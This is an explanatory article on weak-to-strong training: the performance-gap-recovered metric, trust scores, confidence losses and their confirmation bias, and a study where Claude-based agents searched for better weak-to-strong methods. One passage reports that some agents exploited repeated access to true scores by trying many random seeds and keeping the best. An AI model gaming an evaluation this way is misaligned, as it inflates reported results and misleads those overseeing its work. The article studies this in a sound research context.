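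A high performance gap recovered (PGR) can largely reflect what the student could do before training, because PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report their own measure of recovery, which starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead. On general knowledge, the supervisor of Qwen3-14B scored 52.6% and the untrained student scored 79.4%, which already corresponds to a PGR of 78%. Training on random weak labels raised the PGR to 97%. Measured from the untrained student, the same training recovered 87% of the possible improvement.

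The trust network learns from true labels for a related task, so it can't be trained if nobody can check any answers of the relevant kind. Trust scores worked less well when the form of the answer changed, for example from multiple choice to chess moves. They suit a supervisor that is reliable on some recognisable part of the data.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (covered in Import AI, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Qwen3-4B learned to judge chatbot answers from labels produced by Qwen1.5-0.5B. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on the most confident weak labels, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of at most 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

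Several of the agents' methods combine confidence with a second signal. One, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. A student that gives the same answer a probability of 0.95 in both orders scores 0.90 out of 1, while one that gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first is equally confident but scores only 0.09, because its verdict changes with the order. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, favors labels the supervisor is only moderately sure of, on the theory that very confident labels often come from shortcuts.

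A supervisor without true labels could not achieve these scores, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the true PGR each time. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The best method also worked for mathematics and programming. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for programming, where the untrained student's predictions, which it relied on, were much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

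### When the student is confidently wrong

Like the confidence regulariser, the auxiliary confidence loss reinforces the student's answer whether or not it is right. Suppose the supervisor correctly gives an example's true class a probability of 0.9, but the student's prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold. At α = 0.75, the target for the wrong class is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.775, so the loss preserves a mistake that plain cross-entropy would have corrected.

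This confirmation bias does the most harm where the student is overconfident and the supervisor is reliable. Average accuracy can hide this harm. A student may be right on 85% of all examples but only 40% of legal questions, while the supervisor is right on 70% of those legal questions. Training with this loss then raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy on legal questions. Varying α by topic would avoid this, but that requires knowing which model is more accurate on each topic.

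The student can also learn to answer a different question from the intended one, and do so confidently and accurately. People who label statements as true or false report which statements they believe. "Is this true?" and "would a person think this is true?" have the same answer for most examples, so the labels don't determine which question the student learns to answer. If it learns to predict human opinion, a confidence term makes it more certain of those predictions, including the ones where people are wrong. Closer agreement between confidence and past labels is therefore not evidence that the student has learned to answer the intended question.

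Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could easily copy the supervisor, by adding a sentence with the supervisor's label to every prompt. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain cross-entropy, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but lost nearly all of its benefit. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting human judgements, so results with today's weak supervisors may be too optimistic.

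EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The group expects that after many rounds, a model would settle on whatever function is most natural for it to learn, which might have nothing to do with the task. The same could happen with a strong confidence term, since both methods replace the weak model's labels with the student's own predictions.

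Consistency checks, such as swapping two answers, can expose a student that contradicts itself, but not one that consistently answers the wrong question. Detecting the latter requires some examples with more reliable labels than the supervisor's. EleutherAI therefore argues that even a student that generalises as intended needs checking against such examples. Computing PGR also requires true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test the models.
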